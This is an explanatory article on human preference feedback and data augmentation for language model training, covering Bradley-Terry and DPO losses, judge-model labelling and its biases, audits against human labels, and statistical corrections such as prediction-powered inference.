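# Human preference feedback in data augmentation for language model training

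## Preference data and the ways of augmenting them

Language models first learn to continue text. A model at that stage tends to carry on from a question rather than answer it, so developers train it further, partly on comparisons between answers. Each comparison forms a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label recording which answer is better. Researchers call the better answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

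Human preferences are expensive to collect. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while the same judgement from a strong language model costs less than a cent. Developers therefore often start with a seed set, a modest number of pairs that people have labelled, and add augmented pairs, in which a model supplied the label, the answers or both. This can make the dataset several times larger, but it is much less clear that a model trained on it learns the same behaviour it would have learned from human preferences alone.

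In Lambert's account, Christiano and colleagues (2017) had people choose between clips of a program playing Atari games, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) applied human comparisons to summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) applied them to following instructions in general, with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. All three relied on human labels. Then, in Constitutional AI (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model use a list of principles written by people, first to criticise and revise its own answers and then to pick the better of two answers according to one of the principles. Lambert calls this the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in preference training. Model labels have since become common. In most of the popular datasets for methods like the one Rafailov and colleagues introduced, a strong language model rates the answers of other models,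 a pattern that began with UltraFeedback.

### How a label becomes a training signal

For example, a home baker might ask what to do about bread dough that hasn't risen after two hours. Answer A suggests moving the bowl somewhere warmer, waiting another hour, and testing the yeast in warm water with a little sugar. Answer B tells the baker to throw the dough out and start again. A person comparing the two picks A.

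To learn from that choice, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r and makes the choice depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A reward model is a network that estimates the scores. In the common design it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts it to make this loss small, averaged over all pairs:

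reward-model loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted probability that a person picks A is 73%. If A is recorded as chosen, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If B is recorded by mistake, the loss is 1.31. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice. On this pair, that is 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the mistaken one, which is almost three times as large.

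Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Human labels of this kind don't show whether a good answer on bread deserves a higher score than a good answer on tax law.

A developer can use the finished reward model to pick the best of several sampled answers, or as the target of reinforcement learning, which raises the expected score of the model's answers and charges a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round the separate reward model. The penalised problem has an exact solution: the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model (the reference, π_ref) multiplied by e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving this for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry compares two answers to the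 same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and a loss on the language model itself remains. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

In the dough example, suppose the reference model gives answer A a log-probability of −60 and answer B −55 (any particular answer of a few sentences is very unlikely). At the start of training the model equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. After some updates, both answers have a log-probability of −58, so A has gained 2 and B has lost 3. With β at 0.1, the scaled difference is 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. The loss has fallen even though the model is still as likely to write B as A, because the loss measures change relative to the reference.

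Neither loss depends on who supplied the label or wrote the answers, so a developer can add model-generated pairs to the dataset without changing the training code.

### Four kinds of augmentation

The simplest kind keeps existing answers and uses a model to label them. A judge model, which is a language model prompted to choose the better of two answers, is given the dough question with answers A and B and picks A. Constitutional AI took the two answers from an earlier preference dataset, showed them to the judge as A and B alongside the principles, and checked which letter the judge assigned the higher probability. Newer judge models usually write out their reasoning first. Judge models have biases. For example, they tend to favor long answers, so a judge might have picked a padded answer to the dough question over a concise one.

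A second way is to have a model write new answers and then have a model label them. Asked about the dough, it might produce answer C, one line advising the baker to put the bowl in the oven with only the light on, and answer D, seven possible causes under seven headings. The judge picks D, though someone in the middle of baking might well have picked C. A variant called West-of-N samples a pool of answers per prompt and pairs the ones that an existing reward model scores highest and lowest. This guarantees a wide gap in score but not in quality, since the reward model may have overrated the top answer.

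Some preference pairs are labelled by construction, which means the label comes from how a model wrote or edited the answers rather than from comparing them. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to do this. One takes the chosen answer from a stronger model and the rejected answer from a weaker one. Another, RLCD, gives a model two contrasting instructions, such as to be helpful and to be unhelpful, and derives the label from the instruction. The paper's own method starts with a single answer and decides beforehand whether the second should be better or worse. A language model then rewrites the first answer to match, guided by a list of aspects such as relevance and completeness. In the dough example, it might make answer A less complete by dropping the yeast test, and the shortened version would enter the dataset as rejected. If bakers find the shorter advice more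 useful, the label is wrong, and no comparison has been made to catch the error. *RMBoost* offers an optional check by a judge model, which filters out weak pairs but brings back some of the judging that construction was meant to avoid.

They also express the trade-off between sampled and constructed pairs as a formula. Training on synthetic pairs is equivalent to training on human-labelled pairs, with each labelled pair weighted by its probability in the synthetic data divided by its probability in the human data. An invented example shows that a judge model's errors distort the data most on easy pairs, where people largely agree. Suppose the judge errs on one pair in ten, whatever the pair. Where 99 people in 100 favour answer A, the label "B is better" makes up 1% of human labels and 10.8% of the judge's, so it gets almost eleven times its proper weight. Where people split 60 to 40, the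 label for the less popular answer makes up 40% of human labels and 42% of the judge's, so it gets only 5% too much weight.

Label errors drop out of the formula for constructed pairs because the derivation treats the planned label as the true one, an assumption that could fail for the shortened dough answer. The remaining distortion is in the answers, because a model told to spoil a text produces writing that it would seldom produce unprompted. If this shift is small compared with the reduction in label errors, construction is the better method.

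The last kind produces new embeddings instead of text. An embedding is the list of numbers that a language model computes internally for a piece of text. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) train a small network, a variational autoencoder, to compress the embeddings of chosen and rejected answers into short codes (16 numbers each in practice) and rebuild the embeddings from them. Then they add random noise to the codes, keep the most plausible results, and rebuild embeddings from those. They label each new embedding chosen or rejected to match the one it came from, combine old and new embeddings into pairs, and train a small reward model on the pairs.

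Their theory bounds the effect of the noise. Under the best reward function of the type they use, a synthetic pair's score gap is at least that of its original, minus an amount that grows with the noise and with the error of the rebuilding step. Pairs with a wide gap therefore keep their order, but pairs with a narrow gap may flip, and those are presumably the pairs on which human labels were most informative. The bound covers only noisy copies of a pair that a person compared, whereas the pairing rule, as they write it, lets any chosen embedding be paired with any rejected one, even if they come from different prompts.

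Tao and colleagues started from 1,000 pairs drawn from HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. The trained reward model picked the best of 16 sampled answers for each test prompt, and a separate, stronger reward model scored the picks. The average score rose from 1.43 without augmentation to 2.20 with eight times the data, while the best method that generated text reached 1.93. Generating the data took 0.2 hours instead of 3.6. The results depended heavily on the amount of noise. With four times the data, a noise variance of 0.01 gave a score of 1.96, while 0.001 gave 1.63 and 1.0 gave 1.51. The gains are large for a method that takes so little time, but the scores come from a reward model and, in one further comparison, from GPT-4, so they measure agreement with other models. Another drawback is that a person cannot read a synthetic embedding to check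 whether its label is right.

### Where human judgement enters

Human judgement can enter an augmented dataset at six points, and they differ a good deal in how many pairs one human decision touches.

A seed set of human comparisons is the most direct source of human preference. People compare answers in pairs, and developers use the labelled pairs to train a model that labels new ones, or make edited and noisy copies of them. Written principles can influence far more data, because a judge model applies a page of text written by a few people to every pair. The outcome then depends on how the model interprets the wording, and possibly no person ever chose between any two of the actual answers. Developers can also put a handful of human-labelled comparisons in the judge's prompt for it to imitate. This takes almost no effort, but so few examples cannot cover many cases.

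People can also check or correct labels after a model has assigned them. To correct selected labels, they relabel the pairs on which the model seems least reliable. Lambert cites work in which sending a set of difficult pairs to people and the bulk to a model gave the best balance, at least on evaluations that go beyond chat. In a spot check, someone reads a random sample of augmented pairs to estimate how many labels are wrong, and the dataset changes only if the developers act on the estimate. Developers also keep a gold set of human-verified pairs as the reference for checking labels and models. The gold set has to stay out of training because a judge model tuned on it would match it closely and might still do badly on everything else.

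A thousand human labels mixed with fifty thousand model labels make up about 2% of the training signal. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that such mixing does not in general correct the judge model's biases and may even reinforce them. They instead have the judge model label the human-labelled pairs too, estimate its bias from the gap between its labels and the human ones, and subtract that estimate in the training loss.

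### Three tests of whether alignment survives

A claim that augmentation preserves alignment to human judgements can refer to any of three measurements:

1. Label agreement. People judge a sample of the augmented pairs without seeing the labels, and researchers count the matches.
2. Held-out prediction. The reward model trained on the augmented dataset scores human-labelled pairs that it never saw, and researchers count how often the human choice gets the higher score. With DPO, the log-ratio inside the loss can serve as the score.
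3. Human preference for the trained model. People compare its answers with those of a baseline, ideally one trained on human labels alone.

Even label agreement is hard to interpret, because people disagree with each other. If 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, as in the example above, a judge model that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 73% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree with each other only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). A judge can therefore exceed the human agreement rate on such pairs by giving only the majority preference.

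High label agreement does not guarantee good held-out prediction, because the pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. For example, 900 of 1,000 augmented pairs might have correct labels. If the 100 errors are random and unrelated to the answers' content, they mostly weaken the signal, and more data can make up for it. If all 100 fall on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and more data of the same sort will strengthen this bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias, which would make much augmented data resemble the second case. Even correctly labeled pairs can be less useful than expected when they are too easy. Tao and colleagues saw scores fall when they pushed chosen and rejected embeddings very far apart, and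 they suspect that the resulting pairs had become trivial to tell apart.

A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs does not guarantee that the trained model will give good answers. Testing on these pairs only requires the reward model to rank existing answers, whereas training searches for answers that score highly and finds overrated ones along with good ones. A reward model that ranks most ordinary pairs correctly may still be badly wrong about the few strange answers it scores highest. Lambert describes the reward as at best a proxy for what people want, and therefore prone to over-optimization.

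DPO has a similar problem. Suppose the log-probability of the good dough answer falls from −60 to −62 while that of the bad one falls from −55 to −67. The gap has moved by 10 in the right direction, the loss drops to 0.31, and the pair counts as correctly ranked, but the model is now less likely to write the preferred answer. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may not appear in any pair. Lambert notes that this displacement is common in DPO and that its practical effect is not well known.

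The third test requires human judgment and is the most expensive, so researchers often use a judge model instead. The resulting win rate is only as reliable as the judge's agreement with human readers. If the same model also labelled the training pairs, a high win rate may reflect little more than a bias shared by the labels and the evaluation, such as favouring responses with many headings.

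## Audits that compare model labels with human labels

The cheapest way to check augmented data is to measure how often the model and human labels agree on a random sample of the pairs. Several people, usually three, judge each pair without seeing the model label, and their majority vote counts as the human label. Three voters who must choose between two answers always produce a majority.

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the model label matches the human majority. If they match on 180 of 200 randomly sampled pairs, raw agreement is 90%. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure, and the 95% interval, by Wilson's formula for proportions, runs from 85% to 93%. In a dataset of 20,000 augmented pairs, that interval corresponds to between about 1,300 and 3,000 labels that a panel would reject.

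The interval applies only to the average over the whole dataset. Suppose 1% of the pairs are about canning food at home, and the judge model picks the wrong answer on 80% of them. The dataset of 20,000 then has 200 canning pairs, and 160 of them are mislabeled. A sample of 200 contains two such pairs on average, and 13% of samples contain none. If both pairs turn up and both are mislabeled, they are only two of the 20 disagreements in the sample, so auditors have little reason to examine them more closely. They would also learn little by doing so, since two errors in two pairs are still compatible with a model that is right on 84% of the topic. Auditors can fix this for the sensitive topics they think of in advance by drawing a separate sample of, say, 100 pairs from each.

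Raw agreement also includes matches that would happen by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is how often two ratings of the same pair differ. Expected disagreement is how often two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In the example, raters agree 90% of the time. If they pick the first answer about half the time, chance disagreement is 50% and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. If each rater picks the first answer 90% of the time, perhaps because a stronger model always wrote it, chance disagreement is only 18% and alpha falls to 0.44. Many papers instead report Cohen's or Fleiss's kappa, which also correct for chance agreement.

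In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a user's stored preferences should guide an answer, two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test items were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time but had a kappa of zero. The pairs may well be fine, but the check gives no evidence that the annotators would have agreed on a bad one.

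Ties can change the figures too. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert votes. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts 84.9% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.511. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because 84.9% agreement on two equally common labels gives a kappa of about 0.70. Much of the rest probably comes from pairs the experts called ties, which the agreement figure excludes and the kappa apparently includes.

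### How often people agree with each other

Agreement of 90% would be surprising for most preference data, because people don't agree with each other that often. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs (Fleiss's kappa 0.428). Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement close to 80% for 300 pairs of ordinary answers that people compared.

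Other datasets use more labels or more voters, so their percentages look lower and aren't directly comparable. The three annotators of *SocialArena* (2026) chose among four labels and were unanimous on 39% of items, compared with 6% expected from random guessing. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each reply and were unanimous on about a quarter. A judge model did best on the items where the people agreed. On the unanimous items, its agreement was 0.93 with a two-way verdict but only 0.63 on a graded scale.

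People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat comparisons of two answers after three days, 75 comparisons in all. They preferred the same answer both times in only 68.0% of cases, which is low. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The overall rate is more reliable than these two, which come from small groups (46 and 29 comparisons, going by the percentages), so the gap between them could be chance.

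The paper on research reports treats the human agreement rate of 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels. That bound is too low, because a label that always gives the majority preference can exceed the human agreement rate, as in the dough example. Here it could reach up to 83%. Comparison with a majority vote also has a ceiling, because three people are a small sample. If 70% of all possible annotators favour answer A, a panel of three will still side with B 22% of the time, and a perfect label would appear wrong in those cases.

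Model labels that match human labels about as often as human labels match each other may be as good as the average annotator's, or they may be consistently biased on a fifth of the pairs. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish between these cases.

### PADMÉ: agreement before and after filtering

In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) measured how much filtering by judge models improves the labels' agreement with people. Each pair in their data consists of two trajectories, which are full records of an AI agent handling a customer's request, including the conversation and the software tools it used. A language model first writes instructions for performing badly, acceptably or well on one criterion: friendliness, clarity of communication, or resolving the customer's problem. The agent then handles the same task twice, under two of these instructions, and the run instructed to perform better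 gets the label "better".

Two small judge models, one after the other, check each pair. They see the runs in random order, without the instructions. If either picks the wrong run, the pair is discarded and the agent tries again, up to twice. This process produced 1,000 pairs from 1,125 combinations of task and criterion, for $23.63.

For the audit, two panels of three people each compared 75 pairs of runs from the first round of attempts, for a total of 150 pairs. They worked blind, like the judges, and had to choose one run from each pair.

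| Stage | Pairs left | Labels matching the human majority | Agreement (95% interval) | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 150 | 110 | 73.3% (66–80%) | 0.468 |
| After the first judge | 114 | 96 | 84.2% (76–90%) | 0.686 |
| After both judges | 104 | 88 | 84.6% (76–90%) | 0.694 |

The alpha column adds almost nothing to the agreement column. Chance disagreement is about 50%, which makes alpha roughly 2 × agreement − 1, so both columns show the same improvement on different scales.

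The filters removed 46 pairs, or 31% of the sample. They caught 24 of the 40 labels that the human majority rejected, but also removed 22 that it accepted. The first judge removed 36 pairs, including 22 of the 24 with rejected labels. The second judge removed ten more, eight of which had labels the majority accepted. About 15% of the remaining labels still went against the majority.

A filter can raise agreement between model and human labels by keeping only the easy pairs, so Chang and colleagues also asked annotators to rate their confidence from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain). Average confidence was 1.49 before filtering and 1.51 after. The sample was too small to detect differences below about 0.20 between kept and removed pairs, but agreement among the annotators also barely rose (alpha went from 0.350 to 0.383). The filters did change the mix of pairs, keeping 84% of the friendliness pairs,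 where 90% of labels were already right, and only 52% of the clarity pairs. Giving the three criteria equal weight lowers the final agreement between model and human labels to 83.8%, so the change in mix explains less than a point of the gain. On clarity alone, this agreement rose from 62% to 81%. The remaining pairs may be a little easier, but that probably explains little of the improvement.

The result is also closer to the maximum achievable agreement than it looks. Two annotators on the same panel agreed on 67.6% of pairs on average, ranging from 56% to 81% depending on the annotators. Given this much disagreement, even a label that always named the more popular run would be expected to match a three-person majority on at most 89% of pairs.

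However, all six annotators worked at Uniphore, which employs Chang and colleagues, and had a background in software or computer science, so customers might judge friendliness differently. The annotators also saw only first attempts, whereas 230 of the final 1,000 pairs came from retries after a rejection. Each retry gives the judges another chance to accept a wrong label, so agreement could be lower among those pairs. One check does include retried pairs. For task resolution, a program can test whether the agent made the right changes in the company's records. The two runs got different results in 58 of the 329 pairs, and the run labelled "better" had done better in 49 of those 58 (84%). This is very close to the human figure, but it leaves out the 271 pairs where the results were equal.

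PADMÉ's data are for testing models that evaluate agents, and Chang and colleagues used them to rank 25 such evaluators. They did not train a model on the pairs. Their audit is good evidence that a filter can remove more wrong labels than right ones, but losing right labels also hurts training, and the audit can't show whether removing the wrong ones helps enough to make up for that.

### An audit with the labels in view

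*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with annotators judging 98.29% of the labels in the Value Conflict Dilemma dataset to be correct. GPT-4o wrote the data. Each item is an everyday dilemma with two to five options, and each option is labeled with one side of a value conflict, such as risk-taking versus caution. The audit covered 200 scenarios. Each annotator reviewed 25, with some overlap, and saw the scenario, options and labels before deciding whether each label was right.

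This question was easier than the one in PADMÉ. Labelers had to identify the value each option expressed rather than decide which option was better, and GPT-4o had written each option to express a particular value.

Showing annotators the label also changes their task. Blind annotators have to choose a label themselves, while those who see the label only have to decide whether it is defensible. Suppose 80% of options are clear and 20% could go either way. Blind annotators would match the label on all the clear options and about half of the ambiguous ones, for an agreement of 90%. Annotators who see the label and accept any reasonable reading would approve all of them. They may also be tempted to stop looking for mistakes because most of the labels are right.

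Wang and colleagues also report that annotators agreed with each other 97.23% of the time. But two people who each approve 98.29% of labels at random would agree 96.6% of the time, so kappa would be only about 0.18, a milder form of the problem with *PairPref*.

The labels could still easily be 95% correct or better, given how the options were written. But Wang and colleagues report no group that labelled the options blind, so the size of the inflation is unknown. They could have estimated it with little effort by swapping the labels on some options and counting how many of the false labels annotators caught. Without that estimate, the 98.29% can't be compared with PADMÉ's 84.6%.

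### Biases of judge models

Sorting an audit's disagreements, as well as counting them, can reveal a judge's biases. If the model label differs from the human majority on 20 pairs and favours the longer answer in 17 of them, the judge probably has a length bias, since 20 tosses of a fair coin give a split that uneven only about once in 400 tries. Sorting can also reveal position bias, which is a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, or second, and self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own output over that of other models.

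Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judge models, all of which are also among the 21 in the study by Norman and colleagues. Their results on length look almost contradictory:

| Judge model | Position bias (Norman and colleagues) | Correlation of verdict with length (Norman and colleagues) | Lean towards padded answer (Soumik) | Lean towards markdown (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
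| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |

The position figures show how far the first answer's win rate is from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders. A figure of 0.125 means one position wins 62.5% of the time. Soumik's figures are the share of verdicts for the padded or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer, so 0 is neutral and +1 means the judge always picks the padded or formatted one.

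Position bias now varies a lot between models. Among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the highest value, 0.192. The more recent GPT-5.4 still had 0.083, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.004. Soumik found no value above 0.04 and calls the bias negligible, but his test uses two identical answers and lets the judge avoid choosing by declaring a tie. Norman and colleagues swapped answers that differed, as the two answers in a training pair do, so their figures are more relevant to augmentation. They also found that repeating a test doesn't reveal the bias. A model that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reproducible, and the two most biased judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts every time (a reliability above 0.95).

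Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias has become very small. They measured it with a single set of instructions on ordinary MT-Bench pairs, where length is mixed up with everything else that makes an answer good or bad. Soumik wrote 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, almost three times as long, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. Three of the five judges clearly leaned towards the padded answer. All five also preferred a complete answer to a cut-off one at least 88% of the time, so their choices also depended on content. The sample is small, but the test isolates length, which a correlation over ordinary pairs cannot do.

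Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of the five judges. Soumik gave the judges the same content in both plain prose and markdown, and four strongly favoured markdown. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model's own answer may be the better one. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that self-preference may be part of a broader preference for text that is predictable to the judge. If so, using a different model as the judge helps only when the two models differ in which text is predictable to them. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found self-preference in judges that handle images as well as text. Chang and colleagues found no consistent pattern of self-preference, but both runs in each of their pairs came from the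 same model, so no judge could favour its own output over another model's.

Developers usually address position bias by showing the answers in random order. The judge makes as many mistakes as before, but they no longer favour one kind of answer, so they act like random noise. Developers can also ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and keep only the pairs on which both verdicts agree. This removes many bad labels, along with many close pairs. Neither method corrects biases related to length or formatting, because changing the order of the answers does not change either one.

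Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of pairs, independently, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If they are all wrong on the same pairs, the majority is wrong on 10%. In *TaP*, models agreed with each other on more than 90% of pairs, compared with almost 80% for people. Some of the higher agreement is probably due to lower noise, but some could be due to shared bias. A vote among Soumik's five judges, for example, would still favour markdown.

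Soumik's best setup judged each pair in both orders, using a scoring rubric and written reasoning. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, it matched human labels on 71.0% of 400 MT-Bench pairs, a gain of 7.5 points. Part of the gain may come from counting conflicting verdicts as ties, because the human labels in that test include ties, but ties are of no use as training labels.

### Whether human labels record real preferences

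So far, the human majority has served as the standard. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether it should. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) assumes that annotators have a preference and that the task captures it. Survey research gives reasons to doubt this. People answer questions even when they have no opinion, and they often make up a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They also read criteria differently, so "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and comforting to another.

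Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence from two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning there was no preference to measure, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

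These examples don't show how common the problem is. The 44 cases were selected because they were inconsistent, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of that sample, not of all annotations. PluriHarms reports that 36% of ratings of similar prompts differed by 15 points or more, but more than half of those comparisons involved prompts that differed in meaning, where a gap may be reasonable. By the paper's stricter count, 11.6% were strongly inconsistent. Ratings are also less stable than choices between two answers, since someone can use the scale differently from one day to the next and still prefer the same answer.

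The more serious claim is that inconsistent annotators skew harm ratings downward. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the other half, and filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale's upper limit could more simply explain at least some of this, because anyone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look both strict and consistent.

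A choice can be unstable and still informative, which is the best reply to the argument. Someone who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and the Bradley-Terry model represents weak preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences made up on the spot, but not for non-attitudes or for answers that depend on wording and order. Even non-attitudes do little harm if the people who have them choose at random. Suppose 80% of people with a view prefer A, and 40% of the labels come from people without one. If those without a view choose at random, A still wins 68% of the time. If they all pick B because it is longer, A wins only 48% of the time, and the majority label no longer matches what most people with a view prefer.

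The reply is therefore convincing only if the inconsistency is random, and an ordinary audit can't show whether it is random or systematic. If tired annotators and a judge model both favour the longer answer, their agreement will look like accuracy. Auditors can test for this by giving some pairs to the same person twice, with the order reversed, and by allowing "no preference" as an answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only strong preferences for its tests. This makes the gold set more reliable but leaves the close pairs unchecked, where a judge's biases are most likely to decide the label.

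Human labels are still the only direct evidence of what people prefer, so it makes more sense to rate their reliability than to discard them. In PADMÉ, 49% of the majorities were two votes to one, so one annotator changing their mind would have reversed the result. A model label that contradicts such a vote may not be an error, but one that contradicts a unanimous panel very probably is, if people give the same answer when asked again days later.

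## Statistical theory of mixing human and model labels

More data can compensate for random label noise, but it reinforces systematic label bias. The potential size of both effects can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### Random noise and systematic bias

Suppose every pair contains a concise answer and a padded one, and people prefer the concise answer on a share p of the pairs. An unreliable labeller copies the human choices but flips a share e of them at random. The concise answer then wins on this share of the labels:

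(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

When p is 0.70 and e is 0.40, the result is 0.54. The concise answer still wins, as it does whenever e is below 0.5, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 4. Detecting the smaller lead with the same confidence takes about 30 times as many labels.

Noise also distorts the scores that a reward model learns. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 70% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.85 and a 99% preference to a gap of 4.60. After 40% random flips, the gaps are 0.16 and 0.40, so the strong preference stands out much less from the weak one. A developer who knows the flip rate e can recover the original preference by solving the formula for p, which for the weaker preference gives (0.54 − 0.40) / 0.20 = 0.70. Robust DPO, a 2024 method, builds such a correction into the training loss. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes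 that Robust DPO assumes a known flip rate that is the same in both directions.

Judge models rarely err so evenly. Suppose a judge has a length bias and picks the concise answer only 40% of the time. A developer pools 9,000 of its labels with 1,000 human ones:

(1,000 × 0.70 + 9,000 × 0.40) / 10,000 = 0.43

The pooled data now favour the padded answer. Another 90,000 judge labels would lower the share favouring the other answer to 0.403 and make that estimate more precise, so the wrong conclusion would look better supported. The two answers would tie only if human labels made up a third of the dataset.

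### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

A general remedy comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Applied to this example, it has the judge label the 1,000 human-labelled pairs as well. People chose the concise answer on 70% of those pairs and the judge on 40%, so the judge's rate is 0.30 too low. Adding that gap to the judge's rate on the 9,000 new pairs gives the corrected estimate:

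0.40 + (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.70

If both sets are random samples of the same kind of pair, the judge's rate has the same expected value in each, so the two judge terms cancel on average and leave only the human rate. This holds however inaccurate the judge is, which is why Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues can guarantee valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the model that makes the predictions.

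A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. The standard error, which is the typical size of an estimate's random error, is 0.0145 for the 1,000 human labels alone. The corrected estimate has two sources of random error, the judge's rate on the N new pairs and the gap measured on the n human-labelled pairs. With independent samples, their variances add up:

(standard error)² = variance of judge label / N + variance of (human label − judge label) / n

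The second part usually dominates because n is small. It depends on how often the judge and people disagree on individual pairs:

| Estimate | Judge disagrees with people on 40% of pairs (judge's rate 0.40) | Judge disagrees on 10% (judge's rate 0.66) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.0145 | 0.0145 |
| Full correction | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Correction with the best weight | 0.0138 | 0.0098 |

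The model labels improve the estimate at 10% disagreement, but at 40% the developer would get a better estimate by discarding all 9,000 of them. The correction removes bias for any judge, but it reduces the number of human labels needed only if the judge agrees with people on individual pairs. For example, a judge that picked the concise answer on a random 70% of pairs would have no bias on this measure, but using it would still raise the standard error to 0.021.

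The table's last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), which multiplies both judge terms by a weight λ. The estimate uses only the human labels at λ = 0 and applies the full correction at λ = 1. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, so a developer can choose the value that minimizes the error. In the example, the best values are 0.26 for the weaker judge and 0.67 for the better one. With these weights, the weaker judge's 9,000 labels reduce the error as much as just under 100 extra human labels would, and the better judge's as much as about 1,170.

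Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the tuned version as essentially never worse than human labels alone, but that result is for large samples. Frankel and colleagues cite later work by Mani and colleagues (2025), which found that it can be worse when there are few human labels and the judge's labels correlate too weakly with them, probably because λ has to be estimated from the same few labels. Frankel and colleagues also cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many model labels a developer adds.

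### When the correction fails

The two judge terms cancel only if the judge performs the same on both sets of pairs. Training the judge on the human-labelled pairs breaks this condition. If the judge had memorised the labels for all 1,000 pairs, the measured gap would be zero and the corrected estimate would stay at 0.40. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of the problem in housing-price data, where reusing the training data for the correction gave confidence intervals that were too narrow. Developers who train a judge on a seed set therefore need separate human labels for the correction.

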